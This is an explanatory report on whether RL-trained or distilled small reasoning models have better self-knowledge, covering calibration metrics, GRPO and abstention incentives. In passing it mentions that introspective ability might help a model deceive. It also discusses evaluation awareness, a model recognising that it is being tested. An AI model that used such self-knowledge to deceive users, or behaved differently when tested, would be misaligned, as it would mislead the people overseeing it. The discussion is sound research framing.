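# Distilled versus RL-trained reasoning models as a natural experiment on self-modeling

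## Two ways to make a small reasoning model, and how self-knowledge is measured

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out long working before it answers. Developers train small models to do this in two main ways. In distillation, the small model learns to reproduce working that a stronger model wrote. In reinforcement learning (RL), the small model makes its own attempts at problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Both methods can produce a model that solves competition mathematics, but it is less clear whether they leave a model with the same knowledge about itself, such as which of its answers are likely to be wrong or how it will behave in a given situation.

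Companies have released small models of both kinds, some built from the same starting point. This gives researchers a natural experiment, an unplanned comparison that may still separate two causes. If RL-trained models have more self-knowledge than distilled models that solve problems equally well, problem-solving skill cannot explain the difference, and training on a model's own output becomes the leading candidate.

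The answer matters to anyone who relies on such models. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models monitor their own processing, gives the example of a clinical system that answers "I don't know" when key patient information is missing, so that a doctor reviews the case. Lindsey (*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, 2026) expects that models with grounded knowledge of their own reasoning would be more transparent to users, but adds more speculatively that the same ability might help a model deceive. If self-knowledge simply accompanies general ability, every capable model will have it, but if it comes from a model's practice on its own output, developers can increase or limit it through their choice of training method.

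### One problem, two training steps

Both methods start from a base model, a network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning continues that training on selected prompts paired with desired responses, raising the probability of every token in the responses. A reasoning trace is the working a model writes before its answer, often including checks and abandoned approaches. Distillation here means supervised fine-tuning of a smaller model, the student, on the reasoning traces of a stronger model, the teacher.

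*On-Policy Distillation*, by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, is mainly about a hybrid of the two methods, but it explains the difference between them with an arithmetic problem that the student gets wrong by answering 21. The student could get that answer, for example, if the problem were 5 + 2 × 3 and it tended to work from left to right.

In distillation, the teacher has already written a trace such as "Multiplication comes first. 2 × 3 = 6, and 5 + 6 = 11." The training program feeds the problem and this trace to the student and computes the probability *p* that the student gave each successive token. The loss for a token is −ln *p*. If the student gave the opening word "Multiplication" a probability of 0.02, the loss there is about 3.9. If it gave the final "11" a probability of 0.99, having just read "5 + 6 =", the loss is about 0.01. Nearly all of the correction therefore falls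 on the step the student would not have taken. The student never attempts the problem, so the program has no record that it would have answered 21. The student's probabilities affect the size of the correction, but the target text would be the same for any student.

An RL step starts with the student's own attempts. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on one of the first openly released reasoning models, describes a procedure that samples 16 attempts at each question. Suppose twelve end in 21 and four in 11. A program compares each final answer with the stored one and gives the four a reward of 1 and the twelve a reward of 0. The update makes the tokens of the four successful attempts more likely and those of the rest less likely, by an amount that depends on how far each score is from the group's average. The student never receives the rule about multiplication, and an attempt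 that reaches 11 through two cancelling errors gets the same reward as a sound one.

Thinking Machines Lab calls a single grade for a whole attempt sparse feedback, and a teacher's trace dense feedback, because the trace offers something to learn at every token. Sparse feedback can still produce large gains. DeepSeek applied RL directly to a large base model, rewarding only correct answers and the required format, and the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

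Training is on-policy when the model learns from text it has just produced, and off-policy when the text comes from another source. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls ordinary distillation off-policy because the student trains on fixed sequences from the teacher. A known weakness of this method is that when the student makes an early mistake the teacher never made, it is in a situation its training did not cover, and its errors can compound.

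In on-policy distillation, a hybrid of the two methods, the student writes an attempt and the teacher grades each token. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* calls it a core technique in current practice. The student trains on its own text, as in RL, but without a reward for correct answers, so the method can help separate the effects of the two.

| Method | Who writes the training text | Feedback |
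|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Teacher | A target for every token |
| RL with checkable answers | Student | One score per attempt |
| On-policy distillation | Student | A teacher's grade for every token |

Many models have had more than one of these kinds of training. Below, a "distilled model" learned from a teacher's traces and had no RL of its own. A "distilled-then-RL model" received RL afterwards, and an "RL-only model" went straight from base model to reasoning RL. "RL-trained" covers the last two kinds.

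### What a model can know about itself

This report uses "self-modeling" broadly, to mean a model's having and using information about its own abilities, dispositions, internal states or situation. Self-knowledge, the part researchers can score, is the accuracy of what a model says or signals about itself. Lindsey defines the terms more narrowly, using "self-modeling" for facts of the form "in situation X, I would do Y" and "introspection" for access to current internal states. Some of the available tests measure self-modeling in this narrower sense, and others measure introspection.

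The most common test is stated confidence. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) instructed models to work out an answer, reason about how sure they were, and then pick one of ten ranges, from "Almost no chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). Researchers can also compute confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of its answer, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the two measure different things. A third source is a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activations. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that such a probe was 5 to 38 times better calibrated than the confidence the same models stated. A model can therefore score poorly on stated confidence even when its activations contain better information.

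*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) measures abstention, or declining to answer, by counting the factual questions a model leaves unattempted. The count alone is ambiguous, because self-knowledge would show in *which* questions a model declines. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) addresses this by asking models after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it, then comparing the withdrawal rates for wrong and right answers. Results from DeepSeek-R1 show why the comparison is necessary. The model withdrew 91% to 99% of its answers across five sets of tasks, although nearly all of those scored for accuracy were right.

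In self-prediction, a model forecasts its own behaviour. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) used supervised training, without RL, to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model on 500 ordinary questions so that its responses contained arbitrary words in first or second position. The model learned to give the right word when asked, "What will my first word likely be?", a question it had never seen. This test is rather easy to pass by accident, because only the 50 trained words were allowed as output, and a habit of producing the trained word after any question might look like a forecast. Harder versions compare a model's forecasts about itself with another model's forecasts about it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites results in which models predict themselves best, but also a later finding that, for judgments about language, similarity between models explains most of such an advantage.

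Researchers can measure own-text recognition without asking the model anything. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, compare the entropy of a model's next-token probabilities while it reads its own text with the entropy while it reads another model's answers to the same prompts. Entropy is low when the model is nearly certain what comes next and high when many continuations seem possible. A consistent gap means that the model processes its own writing differently, whether or not it can report the difference.

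To test injected-concept detection, experimenters alter the network's activations directly. Lindsey, who works at Claude's developer, Anthropic, recorded a model's activations on text in capital letters and added that pattern to its activations during an unrelated conversation. He then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The two best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named such concepts about 20% of the time at the most favourable injection strength and position.

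A model has evaluation awareness when it represents or says that it is being tested. This is part of what G. and Lindsey call situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own nature and circumstances. They speculate that a model's ability to recognise its own output may be a building block for situational awareness.

### Why one result does not stand in for another

These abilities concern different things, and a model may have one without the others. Zeng and colleagues found that reasoning training brought stated confidence closer to accuracy on mathematics and science, but the same models said "I don't know" far less often on factual questions.

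Cacioli tested 20 models and found a correlation of only 0.17 between withdrawing wrong answers and answering without a hint on a separate task. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from −0.29 to 0.57, so a moderate link remains possible. Individual results suggest more strongly that the two behaviours are separate. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best at withdrawing wrong answers but requested almost no hints on the other task. This could still be a sensible strategy, because taking a hint halved the credit and a model with high confidence in its answer had little reason to take one.

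Evidence from inside the networks also suggests that there may be no single faculty of self-knowledge for a training method to strengthen. In Lindsey's experiments, the layer that mattered most for noticing words someone else had put into the model's response was earlier than the layer that mattered most for detecting injected concepts. G. and Lindsey found that a model's explicit report that its response had been tampered with comes from a different mechanism than its lower entropy on its own text.

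A model can also score well on a self-knowledge test without consulting anything about itself. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) gives the example of a model that lowers its confidence on questions that look hard. This rule makes the model more reliable, but an outside observer could apply it just as well. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, therefore require privileged access, meaning that nobody could solve the test from the input alone. Injected-concept detection meets that condition by design, though they argue that success there may reflect a general sensitivity to anything unusual. Most tests of stated confidence do not meet it. They measure whether a model's confidence is useful, which does not require the model to introspect.

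### Calibration and discrimination

Most of the evidence on distilled and RL-trained models consists of stated confidence, scored in two ways that are easy to confuse. Calibration asks whether the numbers are right on average: of the answers given with 70% confidence, about 70% should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts *n* answers into *M* bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin *B*ₘ by its size:

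$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Zero is perfect. Discrimination asks whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. Its measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For a set *R* of right answers, a set *W* of wrong answers and confidence *c*:

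$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|R|\,|W|}\sum_{i \in R}\sum_{j \in W}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j]\Bigr)$$

Here 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Consider a model that answers ten questions and is too sure of itself throughout:

| Questions | Right answers | Stated confidence | Confidence lowered by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 6 to 10 | 1 of 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

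In the first group, accuracy is 0.6 and confidence is 0.9; in the second, they are 0.2 and 0.5. Each gap is 0.3, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3. Lowering every confidence by 0.3 closes both gaps and reduces the ECE to 0.

To compute the AUROC, we pair each of the 4 right answers with each of the 6 wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the lower in 2, and the same in 10. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71. Subtracting 0.3 from every confidence doesn't change the order of the answers, so the AUROC stays the same. The model is now well calibrated, but its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than before.

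The extreme case is a model that states 0.4 confidence for all ten questions and gets four right. Its ECE is a perfect 0 because its confidence matches its overall accuracy, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

ECE can also improve when a model's confidence does not change. A model that always reports 90% confidence has an ECE of 0.80 if it gets 10% of a test right, and 0.25 if further training raises its score to 65%. Reasoning training raises accuracy a lot, so a fall in ECE on hard problems is weak evidence of self-knowledge unless discrimination also improves or accuracy is held roughly constant.

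Liu and colleagues point out that AUROC mixes the quality of a model's self-monitoring with its performance on the task. Psychologists correct for this with the M-ratio, which divides a measure of how well confidence separates right from wrong answers by a measure of how well the subject does the task. In one comparison the survey describes, AUROC and the M-ratio ranked the same models in exactly opposite orders. So a higher AUROC is better evidence of self-knowledge than a lower ECE, but we still need to compare models of similar ability.

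### The two hypotheses

The first hypothesis is that on-policy pressure drives self-knowledge. G. and Lindsey reason that a base model gains nothing from representing its own part in producing text, because it learns to predict text it cannot influence. But a model that produces its own responses can benefit from recognising that each token it writes becomes part of its next input. During RL, the model produces its own responses, and the result depends on what it did. Distillation may even work against self-knowledge. Thinking Machines Lab cites evidence that a student can pick up its teacher's confident style without the accuracy that justified it.

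The rival hypothesis is that competence drives self-knowledge. A model that understands a problem better can also better detect where its solution might fail, however it gained that understanding. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) reports that accuracy and calibration are closely correlated in reasoning models, and Liu and colleagues find a fairly consistent link between model size and several kinds of self-monitoring, though on a limited set of models. Part of any link between accuracy and calibration may be arithmetic, as the always-90% model shows.

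In Cacioli's tests, ranking models by accuracy gave roughly the reverse of ranking them by how selectively they withdrew wrong answers. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, came 13th for accuracy and second for selectivity. The exact order deserves little weight, because each model took the tests only once and the most accurate ones made few errors from which to estimate a withdrawal rate. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that self-knowledge rises automatically with skill.

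At matched capability, meaning about the same accuracy on the questions that test self-knowledge, the first hypothesis predicts that RL-trained models will still show better self-knowledge than distilled ones, while the second predicts that the difference will disappear. Such matches are feasible. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that about 2 million teacher-written examples would bring an 8-billion-parameter model to roughly 70% on the AIME, and cites a result of 67.6% for RL after an earlier round of distillation.

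Two findings complicate the first hypothesis. G. and Lindsey observed own-text recognition after off-policy training alone, so at least one form of self-knowledge does not require on-policy training. Xi and colleagues argue that rewarding correct answers trains correctness but leaves confidence uncalibrated, because a model gets the same reward for a lucky guess as for a well-supported answer. Even if RL-trained models showed a clear advantage at equal accuracy, it would be unclear whether the advantage came from training on the model's own text or from grading its answers.

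## What each training signal could teach a model about itself

A training method can directly teach a model about itself only if the training uses some information about that model. RL uses such information and distillation does not, which supports the first hypothesis in theory. But the theory is mixed, because there are reasons to expect that distilled models learn to bluff and also reasons to expect that RL makes models overconfident.

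### The two objectives

The RL procedure behind DeepSeek-R1 is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which also writes supervised training and GRPO in one common form. Let *q* be a question, *o* a response of |*o*| tokens, and π_θ the student, a network with adjustable weights θ. The distillation loss averages the −ln *p* terms over the teacher's tokens:

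$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distil}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{o\,\sim\,\text{teacher}}\left[\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|}\log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\right]$$

Let *g*(*o*) be the change in the weights that would make the tokens of *o* more likely, averaged over those tokens. To lower the loss, training moves the weights in this direction:

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{distil}} = \mathbb{E}_{o\,\sim\,\text{teacher}}\bigl[\,1 \cdot g(o)\,\bigr]$$

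GRPO samples a group of *G* responses from the student itself. Leaving out a penalty that keeps the student close to a reference model, its update is:

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{o_1,\dots,o_G\,\sim\,\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \hat{A}_i \cdot g(o_i)\right]$$

In both formulas, the factor in front of *g* sets how strongly to apply that change. In distillation it is always 1. Both the factor and the text are the same whether the student already solves the problem nine times in ten or never solves it.

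In GRPO the factor is the advantage *Â*. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes it out for a program that gives each attempt a reward *R* of 1 or 0:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

When attempts are scored one or zero, GRPO compares each score with the student's own success rate on that question, because the mean score is the share of attempts that succeeded.

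Suppose the student makes eight attempts and two are correct. Its success rate is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and each wrong one gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. Dividing by the standard deviation, √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43, scales these to +1.73 and −0.58. If six of the eight had been correct, each correct attempt would have got only +0.25 before scaling, and each wrong one −0.75. A correct attempt therefore gets a larger advantage when correct attempts are rare. If all eight attempts succeed, or all fail, every advantage is 0 and the student learns nothing from the question.

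*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) rewrites the same update as the difference between the average push towards the right attempts and the average push towards the wrong ones, multiplied by √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the success rate. This weight is 0.5 when the student succeeds half the time, 0.43 in the example above, and 0.22 when it succeeds one time in twenty. GRPO therefore gives most weight to questions the student sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

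So the student's ability shapes every GRPO update, but the 0.25 is a multiplier inside the training program. It appears in neither the question nor the response, and the student gets no reward for predicting it. In *Prospective Hindsight*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) call this gap a "self-evaluation blind spot". GRPO rewards lucky guesses in full and penalises failures equally whether or not the model predicted them. On-policy distillation has the same gap.

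They tried to close it by asking the model, before grading, whether its attempt would succeed, and then doubling the weight of attempts where the prediction was wrong. On science questions late in training, 34% of the attempts that the model expected to succeed failed with the base method, compared with 24% with the extra signal. A control that chose attempts at random only lowered the share to 33%, so the model's mistaken predictions seem to carry useful information. The base method alone had already lowered the share from 75%, without any signal about the model's expectations, but some of that fall is automatic because fewer attempts fail overall as accuracy rises.

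### Imitating a better-informed source

In a 2023 talk on truthfulness, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued against training models purely by imitation. According to the technology news site The Decoder, he described a pretrained model as containing a kind of graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that operates on this graph. If the graph already contains the fact that Star Wars is science fiction, training the model to answer a question about the film's genre teaches it to report facts from the graph. But if the graph doesn't contain the name of the Han Solo spin-off, training the model to answer "Solo" teaches it to answer whether or not the graph contains the fact, even though the answer is true.

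The people who write training data usually cannot tell which facts a model has, so they cannot avoid examples that use facts it lacks. The same problem arises when another model writes the data. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output would learn to hallucinate (produce plausible falsehoods) more often.

Goldberg (2023) explains in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that a model trained on a fact it lacks may memorise that one answer, which does little harm. But fine-tuning is meant to make the model generalise, and here it generalises the habit of making things up. In distillation, the student learns to make up answers from training on facts that only the teacher knew. It may also learn to say "I don't know" where the teacher lacked a fact that the student has.

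The same reasoning applies to stated confidence. Suppose a teacher solves 90% of a certain kind of problem and writes "I am 90% sure" after each answer. A student that copies this phrase after every answer but solves only 40% of the problems has a calibration error of 0.5, even though the examples it learned from were well calibrated. Researchers have since proved related results about teachers with extra information, covered below with the controlled training runs.

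Goldberg expects RL to do better because made-up answers are usually wrong and so score badly in the long run. He also argues more generally, from learning theory, that a learner that sees only demonstrations can settle on a wrong rule if the demonstrator leaves out the examples that would expose it. A learner that tries its own answers will eventually test the rule and find that it is wrong.

In the comments on Goldberg's note, one reader objected that Goldberg assumes fine-tuning leaves a model's stored facts unchanged. If fine-tuning changes all the weights, it may add the missing fact, as pretraining does, and few people would say that pretraining teaches a model to lie. Another reader pointed to OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, in which supervised models hallucinated less than models then trained with RL from human feedback. A third replied that this was true only of the largest model, and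 by a small margin.

The argument is also stronger for isolated facts than for mathematics. A student cannot work out the name of a film, but a trace that shows how to factor a polynomial teaches it a method for new problems. After enough such traces, the student may have the ability that the teacher's confident tone implied. So if distillation teaches bluffing, the effect should be clearest on factual questions.

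### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) describes a different fault, which remains even when a model imitates perfectly. In its smallest example, one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it, and a model learns from records of what the expert opened and found. In these records, opening a box always reveals the prize, so the model can correctly infer that if the expert opens box 1, the prize is in box 1.

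Now the model has to choose for itself. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks each box half the time. If it treats its own choice as it treated the expert's, it infers that the prize must be in whichever box it picked, and predicts success with certainty. The true chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. To avoid it, the model must treat its own choice as an intervention, written do(*a*), which says nothing about facts that were hidden from the chooser. If θ is the location of the prize and *a* the box chosen:

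$$P(\theta = a \mid a) = 1, \qquad P(\theta = a \mid \text{do}(a)) = P(\theta = a) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

When the model makes repeated choices, the error can reinforce itself. In a second example, there are five slot-machine arms. The best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, so the expert is six times as likely to pull a given arm if it is the best. A model that treats its own pulls as an expert's therefore multiplies the odds in favour of an arm by six each time it pulls it. A pull that pays nothing should divide those odds by three, since the best arm fails 25% of the time and the others 75%. Together, these two updates double the odds, so the model becomes more confident in an arm after a pull that pays nothing.

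In one run of 20 rounds, the model pulled the same wrong arm 19 times, although that arm gave a reward only five times. The model settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs where it did not treat its choices as interventions. In the three runs where it did, it ended up mostly pulling the best arm. Three runs of each kind are only an illustration, but the arithmetic shows why the error occurs.

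For a language model, the tokens it writes are actions and the tokens the user writes are observations. In a teacher's trace, a line such as "so *x* must be even" usually appears because the teacher had grounds for it. A distilled student learns to continue with confidence after such lines. When the student later writes such a line, perhaps as a guess, its training has not taught it to continue any differently.

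Ortega and colleagues argue that more data and a more powerful network do not remove this error when the demonstrations depend on something missing from the records. Their argument matters for the rival hypothesis because it gives a reason to expect that two models that solve problems equally well will differ in self-knowledge.

Their remedy is to let the model act and then train it on what the expert would have done at that point. On-policy distillation follows the same pattern, since the teacher grades tokens that the student wrote, but the remedy works only if the teacher has access to the hidden facts. An expert may not be necessary, because enough training on interactions with an environment overcame the delusions in the experiments in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024).

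A model's own text is not enough to teach it about itself; it also has to learn what its actions led to. Ortega and colleagues warn that a model trained on its own output as ordinary text will only confirm its own biases.

They also expect the effect to be negligible when the visible text reveals most of what the expert knew. A mathematical trace that gives a reason for every step leaves out very little of that knowledge, while one that recalls a theorem or a date without support leaves out more. By this argument, as by Schulman's, the problem should be larger for factual recall than for fully written-out mathematics.

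### Why reward can make confidence worse

An argument for the opposite conclusion is based on the loss function. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) point out in *Know When You're Wrong* that minimising the supervised loss is maximum-likelihood estimation, which brings the model's probabilities as close as possible to the frequencies in its training data. RL optimises for high reward and has no such target.

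Suppose answer A is right for 70% of questions of a certain kind, answer B is right for the other 30%, and the model cannot distinguish the two cases. If it learns from the correct answers by maximum likelihood, its average loss is lowest, at 0.61, when it gives A a probability of 0.7. Raising that probability to 0.99 would increase the loss to 1.39. Under a reward for right answers, a model that chose A 70% of the time would succeed on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of questions, while one that always chose A would succeed on 70%. Maximum likelihood therefore favours a probability of 0.7 on A and reward favours 1, although the model has the same information in both cases.

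Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a short argument for why pretraining tends to produce calibrated models. If a model is over- or underconfident about the group of responses to which it gives more than a certain probability, scaling those probabilities up or down together can lower the loss, so the model has not yet reached a minimum. The argument covers only one threshold and does not guarantee low expected calibration error (ECE), but it fits the results for OpenAI's GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after RL.

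GRPO's mathematics also predicts sharpening, in which probability concentrates on fewer answers. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proves that repeated updates raise the student's success rate above the reference model's. The level it reaches depends on the starting success rate and the strength of the penalty that keeps the student near the reference. In *DeepSeekMath*, RL improved the accuracy of a majority vote over several attempts but did not raise the chance that at least one attempt was right. RL seems to have made the model choose more consistently among answers it could already reach.

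This extra confidence is justified on the training questions, because the reward goes to right answers. But the model may be just as confident on new questions when it is wrong.

Even then, self-knowledge can survive sharpening. If sharpening pushes high probabilities towards 1 and low ones towards 0 without changing their order, ECE gets worse and AUROC stays the same. Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern in five released models, using confidence computed from token probabilities. AUROC averaged between 0.75 and 0.81, but ECE was as high as 0.26 for one model. They attribute the poor calibration to RL, which they say is the last stage of training for nearly all modern models. The five models alone cannot establish this, since none was compared with a version without RL. A training experiment on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, described below, tests the claim more directly.

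The maximum-likelihood argument can be true without contradicting Schulman. A student model whose training data never mentioned the Han Solo film may spread its probability sensibly over many possible titles, but any title it samples will be stated as fact. The text then expresses more certainty than the model's calibrated token probabilities support.

Maximum likelihood training calibrates a distilled reasoning model on text like its training data, where the answer follows the teacher's working, but when the student solves a problem, the answer follows its own working. In the teacher's traces, "5 + 6 =" appears after a correct start, so a probability of 0.99 for "11" is justified. If the student reaches a similar line through faulty reasoning, it may be just as certain of the next token with much less justification. The calibration from supervised training may therefore not carry over to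 the answers the student gives.

### When "I don't know" pays

Goldberg's case for RL assumes that making up an answer scores worse than declining to answer. Whether it does depends on the reward. Let a right answer earn 1, a wrong answer −*c*, and an abstention 0. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering pays when:

$$p - c\,(1-p) > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

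| Penalty *c* for a wrong answer | Answering pays when *p* is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.9 |

The first row is the plain right-or-wrong reward. Under this reward, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that when a grader gives only 1 or 0 and abstentions always get 0, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. They also found that nine of ten popular benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so developers who train models to do well on them have an incentive to favor guessing over abstaining.

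Penalizing wrong answers can change the effect of a GRPO update on abstention. Suppose that, of eight attempts at a question, two are right, five are wrong and one is "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the average reward is 0.25. The abstention gets an advantage of −0.25 before scaling, the same as a wrong answer, so training makes it less likely. If wrong answers earn −1 instead, the average falls to −0.375. The abstention then gets +0.375 and a wrong answer gets −0.625, so training makes abstention on this question more likely.

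In general, if the student answers in a share *s* of its attempts and is right in a share *p* of those, the average reward is *s*(*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)), and the advantage of an abstention before scaling is the negative of that. This advantage is positive exactly when *p* is below *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty, GRPO therefore encourages the student to abstain on questions that it tends to get wrong, as measured by its own success rate. Without a penalty, GRPO discourages abstention wherever the student sometimes succeeds and has no effect where the student always fails.

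A penalty is not enough if the model never abstains, because RL can reinforce only what the model already produces. Goldberg therefore suggests some supervised training on "I don't know" answers before RL. Both he and Schulman think supervised examples can teach a model the words for expressing uncertainty, and RL can teach it when to use them. Goldberg adds that either method may make a model abstain too often, and that a suitable reward is hard to design.

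Most of the RL used to train reasoning models simply rewards correct answers. The theory gives no reason to expect models trained this way to abstain better than distilled models, and some reason to expect them to abstain worse.

### Three ingredients of on-policy RL

These arguments rely on different parts of the training procedure. On-policy RL combines at least three: the student trains on its own samples, it gets feedback on its own outcomes, and the update contrasts better outputs with worse ones. Other methods contain some of these parts without the rest:

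| Training method | Student's own samples | Feedback on its own outcomes | Contrast between better and worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | No | No | No |
| On-policy distillation | Yes | No | Between tokens only |
| Training on the student's own correct answers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Preference training on other models' answers | No | No | Yes |
| Supervised training on the student's measured success rate | No | Yes | No |
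| GRPO | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*DeepSeekMath* compared several such methods on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. One version trained on correct answers that the model had sampled before this training began, and another used answers sampled from the current model as it learned. The second was much better late in training, when the current model had moved away from its starting point. GRPO, which also pushes down poor answers, did better still, but it used graded scores from a learned reward model, while the other methods used a simple check for correctness, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pushing down poor answers. The experiment shows that the ingredients can separately affect competence, but it measured only accuracy on mathematics, so their effects on self-knowledge would need to be tested directly.

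If training on its own samples is what gives a model self-knowledge, on-policy distillation should produce about as much of it as RL. Ortega and colleagues' argument suggests that the benefit would appear first in how a model treats its own text. G. and Lindsey also expect a change there as models move from simulating a character to acting as one. But they also find that off-policy training is enough for a model to recognize its own text, which counts against the idea that its own samples matter. They suggest that the cause may be how developers select the training data, or that post-training usually covers only the assistant's side of a conversation, and both could be true of a distilled model.

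If feedback on outcomes matters most, supervised training could work as well as RL, provided that it uses a student-grounded target, which is computed from the student's own results. In the earlier example, a developer could train the student to answer "25%" when asked how likely it is to solve the problem. GRPO uses this number without showing it to the model. Training on it should improve stated confidence and abstention, but there is little reason to expect it to improve own-text recognition.

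If contrast is the important part, preference training should improve self-knowledge even when other models wrote the answers. The model is trained on a better and a worse response to the same prompt and learns to favour the better one. This requires detecting what separates the two, which could also help the model detect when its own work is going wrong. Under GRPO, any benefit from contrast should be greatest on questions where the student succeeds about half the time, because the contrast has most weight there. It should also improve discrimination more than calibration. GRPO subtracts the student's average score before each update, so the contrast indicates which attempts were better than usual but not how good the student usually is.

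## What the comparison of released models must assume

In this natural experiment, the treatment is RL, the control is distillation, and the outcome is a self-knowledge score such as the AUROC of stated confidence. In a planned experiment, one team would start both models from the same weights, give them the same problems and the same amount of training, and test them on the same questions at matched capability.

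Companies train models to perform well, and they change several things at once. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers and company reports, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that a label such as "RL-only" describes a training recipe rather than a single cause. They checked 58 sources for a comparison in which one specified change, with everything else held equal, improved a model's reasoning and made it less factually reliable, and they found none. They studied factual errors rather than self-knowledge, but the result suggests that well-matched comparisons are rare.

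### The available models

DeepSeek's distilled models are the clearest examples of the control condition. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the company fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 samples and gave them no RL. About 600,000 of the samples are reasoning traces from a partly trained version of DeepSeek-R1, and the company kept only traces that reached a correct answer. The rest cover areas such as writing, translation, factual questions and "self-cognition".

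DeepSeek also applied RL directly to Qwen2.5-32B, the base model behind its largest distilled Qwen model, for more than 10,000 steps:

| Test | RL only | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (easier competition mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

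These two models share a starting point, but they are far from matched in capability.

DeepCoder-14B and Skywork-OR1-32B were trained with distillation and then RL. Comparing such a model with its distilled parent holds the starting weights fixed, but it tests what RL adds after distillation, not what RL does instead of distillation. Suppose distillation lowers a base model's AUROC from 0.70 to 0.62 and later RL brings it back to 0.70. The 0.08 gain from RL may only have undone the harm from distillation, and an RL-only model might score 0.70 or well above that. Making such pairs takes fairly little compute. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026), 1,500 steps of RL on DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model took about 160 hours on 32 GPUs.

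Alibaba's small Qwen3 models are easy to misclassify. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and a 30-billion-parameter model that uses only part of its network for each token, were first trained to imitate responses from larger Qwen3 models and then trained with on-policy distillation. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, note that the 8-billion-parameter version did not go through any of the RL stages used to train its teacher. Counting the small Qwen3 models as RL-trained, or as ordinary distilled models, will blur the comparison between the two groups.

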